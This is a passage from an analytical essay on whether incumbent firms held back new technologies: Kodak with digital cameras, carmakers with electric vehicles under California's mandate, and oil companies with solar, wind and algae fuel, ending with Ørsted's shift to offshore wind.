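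The Advantix Preview is the closest thing in Kodak's history to a deliberately weak digital camera. It already had a sensor and a screen, and would have needed little more to save the digital picture. Leaving out that feature kept customers buying film. But an image that looks fine on a small screen may be much too coarse to print, and in the mid-1990s film was far sharper than any digital camera most people could afford. Kodak's managers believed that film-digital hybrids gave customers better value, and some independent reviewers agreed. A *New York Times* columnist wrote that prints from the Photo CD looked like real photographs, unlike the dotted reproductions people were used to.

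Advantix therefore seems more like Polaroid's digital camera with a built-in instant printer than IBM's slowed-down laser printer. Kodak tried hard to make it good but steered it towards what the film business could supply. The $500 million paid for a whole film format, so it can't be treated as the cost of crippling a digital camera. But it shows how much Kodak was still willing to spend on film nearly twenty years after predicting film's end.

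### The best-selling camera that lost money

Kodak spent heavily on digital photography too. Its research spending totaled $28.7 billion from 1966 to 2006, but that also covered film, copiers and drugs. The securities analyst Ty Govatos estimated that electronic photography was costing Kodak $200 million to $400 million a year in operating losses, or between an eighth and a quarter of what film and photographic supplies earned in 1990. He called the effort a "10-year panic", which suggests that it was not short of money.

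Kodak's digital cameras were good and sold well. In 1999 *Business Week* preferred the picture quality of a Kodak camera to that of models from Fujifilm and Sony. *Digital, delayed* (2005), an Associated Press story in The Spokesman-Review, reports that Kodak overtook Sony and Canon in 2004 to lead the US market, and it stayed ahead in 2005. But by 2001 Kodak was losing $60 on every digital camera it sold, according to a Harvard case study cited in PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018), and its digital business did not break even until 2003. Kodak spent heavily to make its digital cameras popular, so it evidently did not want them to fail.

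Shih argues that no film company could have made much money from digital cameras. The components came from semiconductor suppliers that would sell to anyone, so a good engineer could build a camera without a century of experience in photography. By the end of 1998, more than 70 firms were offering over 250 models, so prices fell. Even Sony, a leading electronics company, had the same trouble with televisions once other firms could buy flat panels and television chips. After 2007, smartphones took most of the remaining camera market.

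Kodak struggled in digital photography partly because the market was poor for any firm and partly because it lacked the right skills. It invented the colour filter used on almost every colour image sensor, but Shih thinks it had little hope of competing in mass-producing sensors. Sony entered that business early, to supply its video recorders, and already knew how to make electronics in volume.

Shih calls the charge that Kodak held back digital to protect film "overblown". Sales figures from the late 1990s onward support him, but they don't show whether Kodak gave up on sensors too easily in the 1980s. Shih was also defending a division he had run, and he joined Kodak only in 1997. Stephen Waybright, who worked on Kodak's digital products from 1983 to 1997, replied in the comments on Shih's article that the years before Shih arrived were the ones that mattered. Sasson complained that Kodak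 often "lost its resolve" on projects it had started, including professional cameras and sensors.

### Fujifilm had the same incentive

Fujifilm dominated film in Japan much as Kodak did in America, and had the same reason to protect its film sales. Yet in January 2012 Fujifilm's market value was about $12.6 billion and Kodak's was $220 million, according to the *Economist* article that candlerblog quotes in *Kodak's Slide and Fujifilm's Rise* (2012). Cannibalisation alone therefore cannot explain why only Kodak collapsed.

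From the 1980s, Fujifilm took as much money as it could from film, prepared for digital photography and built up new businesses, including drugs and cosmetics. Its success did not come from winning in digital cameras. Shih attributes it to using the company's skill in chemistry and high-speed coating to make other complex materials.

Kodak had tried something similar. It sold copiers, and in 1988 it borrowed heavily to buy the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion. The copier business barely broke even in competition with Xerox, and the Sterling debt made it hard to keep paying for drug research. Fisher later said that film was the only business generating significant cash, and that it could not fund all the others. Between 1994 and 1996 Kodak sold or spun off its drug, chemical and copier businesses to concentrate on photography, including digital photography. In hindsight, the company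 may have hurt itself by relying too heavily on photography, both film and digital.

### What more investment would have needed to achieve

Kodak's photography division earned $1.4 billion in 2000. At Matteson's estimate of five cents of profit on the dollar, Kodak would have needed $28 billion a year in digital sales to replace those earnings. An industry report from the late 1990s forecast that the world market for digital cameras would reach $10 billion by 2000. If Kodak had won 30 percent of that market at three times Matteson's margin, it would have earned $450 million. The market later grew, and five cents was an executive's rough guess, but a better or earlier camera would have had to earn far more than that to support a company of Kodak's size.

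Extra spending could have saved Kodak only if it had bought something rivals could not easily copy. One candidate was sensors, but Kodak would have had to become a large semiconductor manufacturer in the 1980s, well before consumers wanted digital cameras. Another was a new product that people had to keep buying. Kodak tried this with inkjet printers in 2007, the year the iPhone appeared and people began to share pictures on screens instead of printing them. Kodak also earned useful licence fees from its patents, but they did not prevent its bankruptcy.

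Kodak might have survived as a smaller company, but it needed to shrink its film business cheaply, and digital research could not help with that. Shrinking was difficult because film spoils and the factories made it in enormous batches. Shih remembers when a year's sales of one type of film fell below a single batch. Cinema film kept the factories busy until theatres switched to digital projectors, and Kodak could not cut its costs fast enough.

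## Carmakers and electric vehicles

Carmakers had less choice about when to sell electric cars than Kodak had about digital cameras, because in 1990 California adopted a rule that required them to sell some. The rule makes it easier for outsiders to spot reluctance. If a firm builds about as many electric cars as the rule requires, offers them only where it applies and stops when it is loosened, the firm probably did not want to sell them. Its reason may have been that it lost money on every electric car, rather than that it wanted to protect its petrol cars.

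### The EV1 and California's mandate

General Motors (GM) started work on an electric car before California required carmakers to produce zero-emission cars. In January 1990 it showed an electric prototype called the Impact, and in April its chairman, Roger Smith, announced that the car would go into production, with a goal of 25,000 a year. Later that year the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, required 2 percent of the cars large carmakers produced for California in 1998 to be zero-emission. The share would rise to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003, according to CARB's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation*.

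GM's enthusiasm faded. In 1994 it lent fifty prototypes to drivers, and both the drivers and the motoring press liked them. But *The New York Times* reported that the company was preparing for the car to fail and hoped regulators would postpone or scrap the deadline. The production version, the EV1, had two seats and at first a range of 60 to 100 miles. GM built 1,117 between 1996 and 1999. It offered the cars only on leases that ruled out buying them, and it leased 288 in the first year.

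The EV1 was still a serious piece of engineering. GM spent almost $500 million on the car and related technology, and $8 million advertising its launch. An industry insider put the cost of each car at about $80,000, including research. That estimate must have assumed a much longer production run, since $500 million spread over 1,117 cars is almost $450,000 each. Even at $80,000 a car, GM lost heavily, because three years of payments at $549 a month come to less than $20,000.

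Some other carmakers built even fewer. Honda made about 300 of its electric model, and Nissan and Chrysler each placed about 200 cars, while Toyota had leased or sold 1,484 electric RAV4s in California by 2003. In 1996 CARB had dropped the targets for 1998 to 2002, and in return the seven largest carmakers agreed to put more than 1,800 electric cars with advanced batteries on California's roads by 2000. Most cut production once they had placed the agreed number.

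Wesseling, Niesten and colleagues (2014), in *Business strategies of incumbents in the market for electric vehicles*, tested the mandate's effect in the 1990s by comparing the six large carmakers it fully covered with nine it did not. The six built up significantly more patents, partnerships and prototypes for electric cars, but they did not sell significantly more of the cars. With only fifteen firms, the test could have missed a modest difference in sales. Still, we would expect this pattern if the mandate made firms learn how to build electric cars without making them want to sell any.

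Carmakers also worked to weaken the rule. By 2001 CARB had cut its requirement, due to start in 2003, from roughly 100,000 zero-emission vehicles to between 4,450 and 15,450. GM and DaimlerChrysler still sued in January 2002, arguing that the new rule gave hybrids credit according to their fuel economy, which only the federal government may regulate. CARB's *Updated Informative Digest* recounts that a federal judge thought they would probably win and blocked the rule for the 2003 and 2004 model years. The US Justice Department had sided with the carmakers, Automotive Fleet (2003) reported. CARB then rewrote the rule and delayed its percentage targets to 2005. Work Truck's *Automakers, California Resolve Clean-Air Fight* (2003) reports that the two sides settled in August 2003.

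### Was there any demand?

GM maintained that too few people wanted the EV1. In 2005 a spokesman said the car had a passionate following, but never one large enough for a viable business. Critics said GM had hidden the demand. The actor Peter Horton wrote in 2003 that GM had offered him a place on a waiting list of a few thousand people. Wesseling and colleagues cite a book by Sherry Boschert, a campaigner for electric cars, for the claim that GM concealed its waiting lists. They also report that GM and Toyota paid for a study that found the average consumer would not accept an electric version of Toyota's RAV4 even as a gift.

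If GM did hide the waiting lists, it misled the regulator. But a long list would not have shown that the EV1 could pay for itself, because people were queuing for a car offered at a fraction of its cost. The better evidence for GM's position comes from CARB, which had reason to want the mandate to succeed. In 2003 CARB acknowledged that the cost of battery cars had not fallen significantly since 2001 and that their marketing had met with "only modest success". The carmakers were partly responsible for low sales, but they did not control year-to-year battery prices.

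Cost is a weaker explanation for what GM did with the cars afterwards. In February 2002 it told drivers it would take the cars back. Fifty-eight drivers sent deposit cheques and offered to pay for all maintenance if they could extend their leases, but GM returned the money. By August 2004 it had collected every leased car. It gave about forty to museums and universities, with the powertrains disabled, and crushed most of the rest.

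GM said it could not guarantee parts and safe repairs for such a small fleet. The worry had some basis, since GM had recalled 450 of the cars in 2000 over a charging fault that could start a fire. But Toyota sold many of its electric RAV4s to the people who had leased them, and almost 500 were still running in California in 2012. A thousand old two-seaters could hardly have taken sales from GM's petrol cars. They might have embarrassed GM, which was telling regulators that electric cars did not work, but this is a guess, and by late 2003 GM had already won most of what it wanted from CARB. Rick Wagoner, then GM's chief executive, later called ending the programme his biggest regret, mainly because it damaged GM's image.

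GM could build a good electric car, but at 1990s battery prices it could not have sold one profitably to many people. It was also unwilling to keep losing money while costs fell. A desire to protect its petrol cars may have added to that reluctance, but the losses were large enough to explain it.

### The battery patents

A second accusation concerns the EV1's later battery, which used nickel-metal hydride. It stored about 55 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with 32 for the last lead-acid version, and raised the car's range to as much as 150 miles. Energy Conversion Devices, founded by the inventor Stanford Ovshinsky, owned important patents on it. GM sold its stake in the company's battery venture to the oil company Texaco, which merged with Chevron in 2001. Until 2009, Chevron and Energy Conversion Devices each owned half of the resulting business, Cobasys.

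On one reading, Chevron shelved a technology that threatened petrol. An oil company stood to lose more from good car batteries than a battery maker stood to gain, so it had a motive for preemption. Cobasys reportedly turned away small orders for large batteries. It also enforced its patents against a Japanese rival, and the settlement restricted that rival's sales in North America for several years. Ovshinsky later said that forming a joint venture with an oil company had been a mistake.

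On the other reading, Cobasys was an ordinary business that did badly. Chevron's subsidiary put $180 million into it, which is a lot to spend on a technology it wanted to suppress. Cobasys sold batteries for hybrids and backup power, and a manufacturer can reasonably refuse orders too small to cover the cost of setting up production. Lithium-ion batteries were also overtaking nickel-metal hydride. When the two owners could not agree on further funding, they sold Cobasys to a company that made lithium-ion batteries for cars.

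Chevron had a motive to keep the batteries off the market and some of the control it needed to do so, but no published record shows that it decided to. GM stopped making the EV1 in 1999, before any oil company owned the patents, so Chevron could at most have delayed later electric cars, until lithium-ion batteries made the patents less important.

### Compliance cars

Carmakers introduced no new full-size electric cars in California for several years after 2003. Around 2012, as CARB prepared to raise its requirements for the first time, several of them released what the industry calls compliance cars. Most were electric conversions of existing petrol models, offered in small numbers and in few states.

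| Car | Years | Where offered | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota RAV4 EV | 2012–2014 | California | About 2,600 |
| Honda Fit EV (lease only) | 2012–2014 | California and Oregon, later parts of the East Coast | About 1,100 planned |
| Chevrolet Spark EV (GM) | 2013–2016 | California and Oregon, later Maryland | About 7,000 |
| Fiat 500e | 2013–2019 | California and Oregon | Not reported separately |

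In 2014 Sergio Marchionne, who ran Fiat Chrysler, told an audience in Washington that he hoped people would not buy the electric Fiat 500e, because the company lost $14,000 on each one.

Selling a car at such a loss makes sense because the rule requires a carmaker to collect credits in proportion to its total sales in California. It can earn them by selling its own clean cars or buy them from another company. Suppose a firm owes 6,000 credits, each electric car earns 3, and the firm loses $14,000 per car. It can meet the rule by selling 2,000 cars at a total loss of $28 million, or about $4,667 per credit. In general, a firm that loses *L* on a car worth *k* credits pays *L*/*k* per credit. It should build its own cars if that is cheaper than buying credits from a rival or breaking the rule, which brings penalties and possibly fewer sales of profitable petrol cars. Once it has sold 2,000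 electric cars, selling more only adds to its losses unless it can sell the spare credits for more than about $4,667 each.

The credits also help to explain where carmakers sold electric cars. Under what CARB called the travel provision, carmakers could count an electric car sold in one participating state towards their obligation in another, so they did not need to sell the cars in every state. Wesseling and colleagues report that ending this provision for battery cars in 2018 meant carmakers would have to more than double their sales.

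Credits had produced odd results before. Around 2000 Ford and DaimlerChrysler bought makers of neighbourhood electric vehicles because the vehicles were a cheap source of credits. These are little more than golf carts, with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. GM then arranged to have 5,000 built and let people use them for free. At the same time it sponsored a state bill to keep such vehicles off faster roads, which DaimlerChrysler said would make them useless. Under the 2003 rules a fuel-cell car could earn 40 credits, compared with 12 for a full-size battery car, so a carmaker could meet much of its obligation with a few test vehicles.

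Marchionne's remark shows that Fiat did not want to sell the 500e, but it is weak evidence for the replacement effect, because a newcomer with no petrol cars would not have wanted to sell the 500e at a loss of $14,000 either. If a buyer would otherwise have bought a petrol Fiat that earned the company, say, $1,000, losing that sale raises Fiat's cost of selling the electric car only from $14,000 to $15,000.

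The loss was partly a result of Fiat's own plans, however. A firm that expects to build only a few thousand cars has to spread its development costs over those few cars, and it gets no discount on batteries. Nissan planned for much higher sales of its Leaf, which it designed as an electric car from the start and sold across the United States and abroad. It had sold 100,000 of them by January 2014. Nissan also had petrol cars to protect, so an incumbent could evidently have tried harder than Fiat did. It is less clear whether Fiat would have made money by doing so, because Nissan's early sales were well below its projections.

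Tesla built only electric cars and sold its spare credits to other carmakers, including GM and Chrysler. By doing the minimum and buying these credits, the incumbents helped fund their most dangerous new competitor.

### Which carmakers moved first

The replacement effect predicts that the carmakers earning least from petrol cars should be the keenest on electric ones. Wesseling and colleagues found some support for this in data from 2007 to 2011. Three of the fifteen largest carmakers, Nissan, Renault and Mitsubishi, combined below-average profits with above-average electric patents, partnerships and prototypes. They sold about eight times as many electric cars, on average, as the other twelve. Toyota, Volkswagen and GM had the technology but higher recorded profits, and sold no fully electric cars in that period. Neither low profits alone nor technology alone made a significant difference.

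The result fits the theory but rests on very few decisions. Nissan and Renault were allied and developed their electric cars jointly, so the three firms made closer to two independent decisions. Net income is also a crude measure of what a firm has to protect. GM counts as profitable, although it went bankrupt in 2009.

A much larger study explains why a carmaker might stay with petrol engines without wanting electric cars to fail. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) sorted car-industry patents from 80 countries into "dirty" patents for combustion engines and "clean" patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars. They found path dependence, meaning that a firm with a history of dirty patents tends to produce more of them, and likewise for clean ones. Engineers who have spent decades on engines are better at improving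 engines than at designing batteries. This looks like Henderson's finding about the makers of chip-making machines, whose experience with the old technology became a handicap.

But Aghion and colleagues also found that firms shift towards clean patents when fuel prices, including taxes, are higher. If carmakers had been unable to work on clean cars, fuel prices would not have changed what they invented. Their preference for combustion engines was therefore at least partly a response to what they expected to sell.

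Carmakers also tended to oppose the mandate less when they had plug-in cars to sell. *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation* (Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert, 2015) compares carmakers' patents and sales with their attempts to influence the mandate. Between 2000 and 2006, GM made 90 comments on the mandate, and 84 percent of them opposed it outright. From 2007 to 2013, when GM was developing and selling a plug-in hybrid, that share fell to 18 percent. Nissan, which had the Leaf to sell, supported the mandate in 97 percent of its comments. Chrysler's opposition also softened, although it had few plug-in cars to sell, perhaps because the government had just bailed it out.

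Anyone who read only the companies' own statements would have overestimated the change. During the 2012 revision, 7 of the 151 comments from individual carmakers were hostile to the rule, compared with 53 of the 69 from their trade associations and lobbying coalitions. Interviewees told Wesseling and colleagues that companies left the "dirty work" to these groups because opposing clean-air rules had become embarrassing.

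### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

By the early 2020s the big carmakers were investing far more in electric vehicles than a compliance strategy required. GM said in 2021 that it hoped to sell only zero-emission cars by 2035. These plans later led to large losses. In December 2025 Ford announced about $19.5 billion in charges, mostly for cancelled electric models and batteries. GM took a $6 billion charge for cutting its production of electric cars and batteries. Early in 2026 Stellantis, which now includes Fiat Chrysler, announced charges of about €22 billion and blamed them largely on overestimating how quickly drivers would switch.

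The losses have continued. Ford had a net loss in the second quarter of 2026 because of more than $4 billion in charges from its move away from electric cars (Bourgeois, 2026, *Ford en baisse sur le deuxième trimestre 2026*). Some of those charges may be part of the total announced in December. In the third quarter Ford earned $2 billion, but its electric division lost $1.1 billion (Robles, 2026, *Ford Posts $2 Billion Profit as EV Business Loses $1.1 Billion*). GM delivered about 25,500 electric cars in the United States that quarter, down from 66,501 a year earlier, and it plans to close a battery plant near Detroit by the summer of 2027 (Williams, 2026, *The electric car slows down, GM closes battery factories*).

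A company records a write-down when a factory, a tool or a contract is worth less than the value on its books. Charges on this scale are good evidence of real effort, because selling a few thousand cars in California doesn't require billions of dollars' worth of factories. They are weaker evidence of the quality of the effort, and they don't explain why it failed.

Policy explains much of the American collapse. A federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers ended on 30 September 2025. According to a Reuters investigation described in Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA), Ford (F), and GM (GM) Face a Weaker EV Market*, this was the main reason so many projects had failed. Buyers rushed to use the credit in the third quarter of 2025, so GM's fall of 62 percent a year later exaggerates the drop in underlying demand. The federal government has also moved to revoke California's permission to enforce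 its newest rules, a step CARB calls illegal. Carmakers therefore have less reason to sell electric cars at a loss.

Weak demand cannot be the whole explanation, because other companies have sold many electric cars. In 2025 the Chinese company BYD sold about 2.26 million fully electric cars and Tesla about 1.64 million. Tesla never had a petrol business, and BYD, which began as a battery maker, stopped building petrol-only cars in 2022. Both had years of experience with batteries and electric drivetrains before the American incumbents tried to build electric cars in volume. BYD's success suggests that Ford and GM were late and that their costs were too high. It does not show that they could have done the same in the United States, because BYD also had generous support from the Chinese state.

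GM's retreat was also a choice. *GM narrows 2026 EBIT guidance, approves $20bn share repurchase* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the company expects an adjusted operating profit of $14.5 billion to $15.5 billion in 2026. GM could have afforded to keep losing money on electric cars, but it decided to buy back shares instead. One possible reason, based on the theory of preemption, is that high tariffs keep BYD's cars out of the United States, so GM can slow down at home without losing many customers to its strongest electric rival. GM's retreat is consistent with the replacement effect, but a firm with no petrol cars might also have cut production after losing a $7,500 subsidy on each sale.

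*Ford Execs Stick to 2029 EV Breakeven Target* (De Lombaerde, 2026) reports that Ford still expects its electric business to break even in 2029 and plans to spend more next year on batteries and an electric pickup called the Fathom, with revenue growing from early 2028. The pickup will be a better test of Ford's willingness to threaten its core business than any of its earlier electric cars, because it has to compete for buyers with the petrol trucks that earn much of Ford's profit. It may also have neither a tax credit nor a strict mandate to support it.

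## Oil and gas companies and renewable energy

Oil companies made solar panels and built wind farms without a rule like California's forcing them to, and for a time some were among the world's largest solar manufacturers. They later sold or closed those businesses, and since 2023 several have again cut their renewable plans. Low profits may explain the retreat better than critics' conclusion that the industry never wanted renewable energy to succeed, because an oil company loses very little oil revenue when it builds a wind farm.

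### The oil companies' solar businesses

In 1973 Exxon set up a subsidiary, Solar Power Corporation, to make solar cells for use on the ground. Until then, the main customers for solar cells had been satellite builders. A former Exxon manager recalls in WHYY's *How big oil of the past helped launch the solar industry* that colleagues were asking what the company would do if it could not be in the oil business. The subsidiary's founder, the chemist Elliot Berman, saved money by using silicon wafers that chipmakers had rejected. He found early customers inside Exxon, where solar panels complemented the oil business because they could power unmanned platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, which ran on batteries that weighed several hundred pounds and cost over $2,100 each.

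Mobil, Atlantic Richfield (ARCO) and Amoco followed. Peter Varadi, who co-founded the solar company Solarex and later took money from Amoco, disputes the idea that the oil industry was solar power's "Big Bad Wolf". In a passage quoted in CleanTechnica's *A Review of Sun Above the Horizon*, he credits oil companies with paying for early solar factories when no other investor would.

ARCO invested over $200 million in solar cells in about a decade and became the world's largest maker of them, but it never made a profit on them. In 1990 it sold the business to Siemens for an estimated $30 million to $50 million. Bill Yerkes, who had founded the business and sold it to ARCO, estimated that tax credits covered 90 percent of the spending. If so, ARCO's own cost was nearer $20 million, and the investment is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks.

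The historian Eisler, in *From petroleum to power sources*, attributes this first retreat to the end of the energy crisis. The oil price fell from over $35 a barrel in 1980 to $10 in 1986, and the Reagan administration phased out solar subsidies. Exxon sold its solar subsidiary in 1984.

BP and Shell tried again when governments began to subsidise solar power for environmental reasons. In the early 2000s they were the world's second- and fourth-largest makers of solar cells. According to Eisler, the boom then caused a shortage of purified silicon, and the two companies produced little of their own. High prices attracted new suppliers, the 2007 recession turned the shortage into a glut, and cell manufacturing moved to China. Both companies had left the solar business by about 2011.

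Solar companies with no oil business to protect also failed. Q-Cells, a German company that investors had valued at $10 billion in 2007, went bankrupt in 2012, within months of several other German solar companies. But First Solar, an American solar company, survived the same fall in prices.

The oil companies may also have managed solar badly. Yerkes complained that ARCO brought in managers who did not understand the technology and backed a type of cell that he considered unviable. For *Why the oil companies lost solar*, Miller (2013) interviewed former employees of BP Solar and Shell Solar and concluded that the companies should have run solar as separate businesses. As with Polaroid's digital cameras, the parent company funded the new business but brought habits that did not suit it.

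Exxon's work on batteries suggests a limit to its willingness to invest in alternatives to petrol. In the early 1970s it paid for some of the research behind the lithium-ion battery, as a hedge in case carmakers turned to electric cars. It later became a major supplier of separators, the thin membranes that keep a battery from short-circuiting, and began developing tougher ones for plug-in hybrids. Eisler argues that Exxon could accept plug-in hybrids because they still burned petrol. Exxon left the business around 2011, when profit margins were shrinking, so protecting petrol sales does not seem to have been the immediate reason.

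### What oil companies say and what they spend

In *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022) compared what the four companies said, planned and spent from 2009 to 2020. They first counted how often 39 climate and energy terms appeared in annual reports, adjusting for length. Shell's use of "renewable" rose from 3 mentions to 91, and BP's use of terms about changing its business rose from 50 to 418.

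They then scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosure and 11 for actions. A company got 1 point for evidence of progress, lost 1 for evidence of the opposite, and got 0 if the documents contained neither. Pledges rose steeply after 2016, especially at BP and Shell, while actions lagged far behind. Chevron and ExxonMobil never scored above zero for actions. Shell promised to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but disclosed a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion.

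The most informative data are on spending, though they came from outside analysts because the companies did not publish consistent figures. Between 2010 and late 2018, BP put just over 2 percent of its capital spending into low-carbon energy, Shell put in 1.33 percent, and the two American companies each put in less than 0.25 percent. These figures may still overstate some of the companies' investment in low-carbon energy, because they include carbon capture, which can prolong the use of fossil fuels.

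Li and colleagues conclude that accusations of greenwashing are well-founded. Their evidence supports that conclusion about the companies' claims to be transforming themselves, but does less to explain why they weren't. It also ends just as BP and Shell were announcing their largest plans.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Sustainability*, Marcel Llavero-Pasquina and Antonio Bontempi examined the ownership of more than 53,000 wind, solar, hydroelectric and geothermal projects and matched the owners with the 250 largest oil and gas producers (OGV Energy, *Top 250 oil and gas firms own just 1.5% of the world's*). These producers account for 88 percent of world output, but only a fifth of them had a renewable project in operation (Docter Loeb, 2025, *Fossil fuel companies claim to invest in renewables*). Together they owned 1.42 percent of the world's renewable capacity. They had bought more than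 half of that from others, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Big Oil is not a partner in the energy transition*, and buying capacity does not by itself add to the world's total.

The study also found that renewables made up 0.1 percent of the energy these firms extracted. TotalEnergies had the highest share, at 1.5 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for BP and 0.35 percent for Shell. This measure somewhat understates the firms' renewable activity. Engines and power stations waste much of the energy in fuel as heat, so a unit of wind power can replace two or three units of oil or gas. Ownership records also leave out projects that a company built and then sold. But the overall share would still be small after correcting for both.

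Llavero-Pasquina told Docter Loeb that companies build these projects as tokens, to look like necessary allies in the energy transition, though ownership data cannot show that motive. He also argues, in Outlook Business' *World's Largest Oil, Gas Companies Involved in Under 1.5% Renewable Energy Projects*, that the companies' contribution should be judged solely by how much fossil fuel they leave in the ground, which means that even a large wind business would not count.

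Oil and gas companies have recently cut their low-emissions investment, which was already low. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, put it at $22 billion in 2024, according to the news agency Trend. That was 25 percent less than in 2023 and only 2.5 percent of the industry's capital spending. The research firm BloombergNEF reports higher shares but also a decline, from 10 percent ($38 billion) in 2024 to 6.5 percent ($25.7 billion) in 2025 (Semenova, in *Oil and gas companies have cut spending on environmental projects by 30%*).

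The two sets of figures seem to differ because BloombergNEF covers a smaller group of companies. The IEA's figures imply total capital spending of about $880 billion, while BloombergNEF's imply $380 billion in 2024 and $395 billion in 2025. Total spending in BloombergNEF's group rose slightly, while the low-carbon part fell by a third. Holder reports in *Oil and gas majors slashed low carbon spending by 65 per cent* that seven leading companies cut their low-carbon spending by almost two thirds in 2025, to the lowest level since 2019.

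The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) estimates that about $665 billion a year now goes into renewable power projects. Even if the oil and gas industry's entire $22 billion had gone into such projects, it would have supplied about 3 percent of that.

### ExxonMobil's algae fuel

ExxonMobil promoted its plan to make fuel from algae more than any other low-carbon project. Algae turn sunlight and carbon dioxide into oil, but strains that store a lot of oil tend to grow slowly. In 2009 the company said it would spend up to $600 million on the problem if the research met its milestones. Its main partner was Synthetic Genomics, co-founded by the geneticist Craig Venter.

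The partners struggled to meet the milestones, and in 2013 they went back to basic research. Rex Tillerson, then Exxon's chief executive, said that year that commercial fuel was probably more than 25 years away. In 2017 the partners reported a modified strain that stored about twice as much oil without growing much more slowly. A year later Exxon set a target of being technically able to produce 10,000 barrels a day by 2025.

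That target was small for Exxon. Li and colleagues put its 2020 output at the equivalent of 3.76 million barrels a day, so 10,000 barrels would have been about 0.27 percent of it. The target also required only the "technical ability" to produce that much, so Exxon could have met it without producing any fuel. Yet Exxon featured algae for years in its television and online advertising, including a paid article that the advertising studio of *The New York Times* produced in 2018. According to the radio station MTPR, Exxon's "Energy for a strong America" campaign featured solar power in a similar way in the 1970s.

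Exxon stopped funding its partner, by then called Viridos, at the end of 2022. It had spent about $350 million on algae, or roughly $27 million a year. This was around 0.1% of its usual capital spending, but a reasonable budget for laboratory research that had not yet produced a suitable strain.

Exxon's algae project probably failed simply because making fuel from algae is hard, and there is no sign that the company had a working fuel and shelved it. Other oil companies had given up on algae years before Exxon did, and so had start-ups with no oil business to protect. Solazyme, one of the best known of these start-ups, turned from fuel to food ingredients and went bankrupt in 2017.

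The advertising is harder to defend because viewers could not have known that the chief executive thought the fuel was decades away, or that the target was a fraction of one percent of Exxon's output. The research could also help Exxon even if it never produced fuel. Li and colleagues suggest that green messages ease public pressure and let oil companies continue their main business for longer. If so, Exxon could sincerely hope the research would succeed and still lose little if it failed.

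### BP's change of strategy

BP went further than its rivals in promising to shrink its core business. In 2020 it said it would cut oil and gas production by 40 percent by 2030 and raise low-carbon investment to $5 billion a year. In 2023 it reduced the planned cut to 25 percent. In February 2025 it dropped the cut, raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year, and lowered planned spending on its "transition" businesses by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion.

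Murray Auchincloss, then BP's chief executive, said the company had gone "too far, too fast". BP's shares had lagged behind its rivals', and the activist investor Elliott Management had bought a large stake and was pressing for changes. BP then sold its American onshore wind business. Auchincloss left in December 2025, and his successor, Meg O'Neill, came from the Australian oil and gas company Woodside.

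BP's rivals also cut back, though their original plans were less ambitious. According to Trend, Shell cut the share of its budget meant for low-emissions energy from up to 20 percent to 10 percent, and the Norwegian company Equinor lowered its goals. In December 2025, ExxonMobil reduced its planned low-emissions spending through 2030 from $30 billion to $20 billion.

If these companies had left renewables mainly to protect oil, we might expect them to put the money into oil instead. BP planned to do so, but the group as a whole has been cautious about investing in oil too. The IEA reports that annual investment by seven large Western oil companies has more than halved since 2013 and 2014. When conflict in the Middle East pushed up oil prices in 2026, only ConocoPhillips raised its investment plan, by 2 percent. Most of the others said they would use the extra earnings mainly for dividends,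 share buybacks and paying down debt. The companies seem to be responding to shareholders who want cash now, which limits spending on new oilfields as well as wind farms.

### Low returns, the oil price and lobbying

BP told investors in 2023 that it expected renewable power to return 6 to 8 percent a year before borrowing, well below what oil companies usually expect from oil and gas. At 7 percent, a $1 billion wind farm earns $70 million a year, while an oil project of the same size returning 15 percent earns $150 million. The oil project is riskier, so the comparison is not quite fair, but a pension fund happy with a steady 7 percent can buy the wind farm itself, without an oil company. Peter Voser, then Shell's chief executive, said in 2010 that Dutch shareholders had given him a clear answer when he asked whether they wanted wind power or a financial return.

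Oil companies' skills also help them in only some parts of the renewable energy business. They know how to build large structures at sea, but in selling electricity they compete with specialists. Investing little in renewables can therefore make sense for shareholders even if it is bad for the climate.

Cannibalisation adds surprisingly little. Suppose a company sells 2 percent of the world's oil, and its new wind farm charges electric cars that would otherwise have burned $100 million of oil a year. Suppose also that a 1 percent fall in oil demand lowers the price by 2 percent. If the company keeps producing as much as before, the lower price costs it

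0.02 × 2 × $100 million = $4 million a year.

Other producers bear the remaining $196 million. Kodak was in a very different position, because when customers switched to its digital cameras, the film they stopped buying was mostly Kodak's own. The $4 million is probably too high, since most wind power replaces coal and gas in power stations rather than oil. The effect could be larger for a company that sells gas to the same region, because gas is harder to ship around the world than oil.

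The same arithmetic gives oil companies a strong reason to oppose climate policy. On these assumptions, a law that cut world oil demand by 1 percent would cost a company with $50 billion in oil sales about $1 billion a year. All producers would lose money, so they share an interest in delaying such laws. A single wind farm doesn't give them a common interest of this kind. An oil company could therefore sensibly build wind farms while lobbying against carbon taxes.

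There is good evidence of such lobbying. Li and colleagues cite reports that all four companies they studied kept lobbying to block or weaken carbon pricing while publicly supporting it. In 2021 Greenpeace's investigative unit secretly recorded Keith McCoy, an Exxon lobbyist, saying that the company's support for a carbon tax was a talking point and that the tax would not happen. Exxon's chief executive said the remarks did not represent the company's position. Still, an oil company's lobbying probably reveals more than its wind budget does about whether it is holding back renewable energy.

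One part of the replacement effect still applies to oil companies. A company that announced a rapid move away from oil would have to write down the value of its reserves, which would hurt its share price. Li and colleagues mention this as a reason for delay. The risk of a write-down applies much more to replacing the whole business, as BP briefly proposed, than to adding a few solar farms.

### Ørsted

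The Danish company Ørsted did replace its whole business. Under its old name, DONG (Danish Oil and Natural Gas), it produced oil and gas and burned coal in power stations. In 2009, fossil fuels supplied about 85 percent of its heat and power, and it set a goal of producing that share from renewable sources by 2040. It reached the goal in 2019. By then it had sold its oil and gas fields, in 2017, and become the world's largest developer of offshore wind farms.

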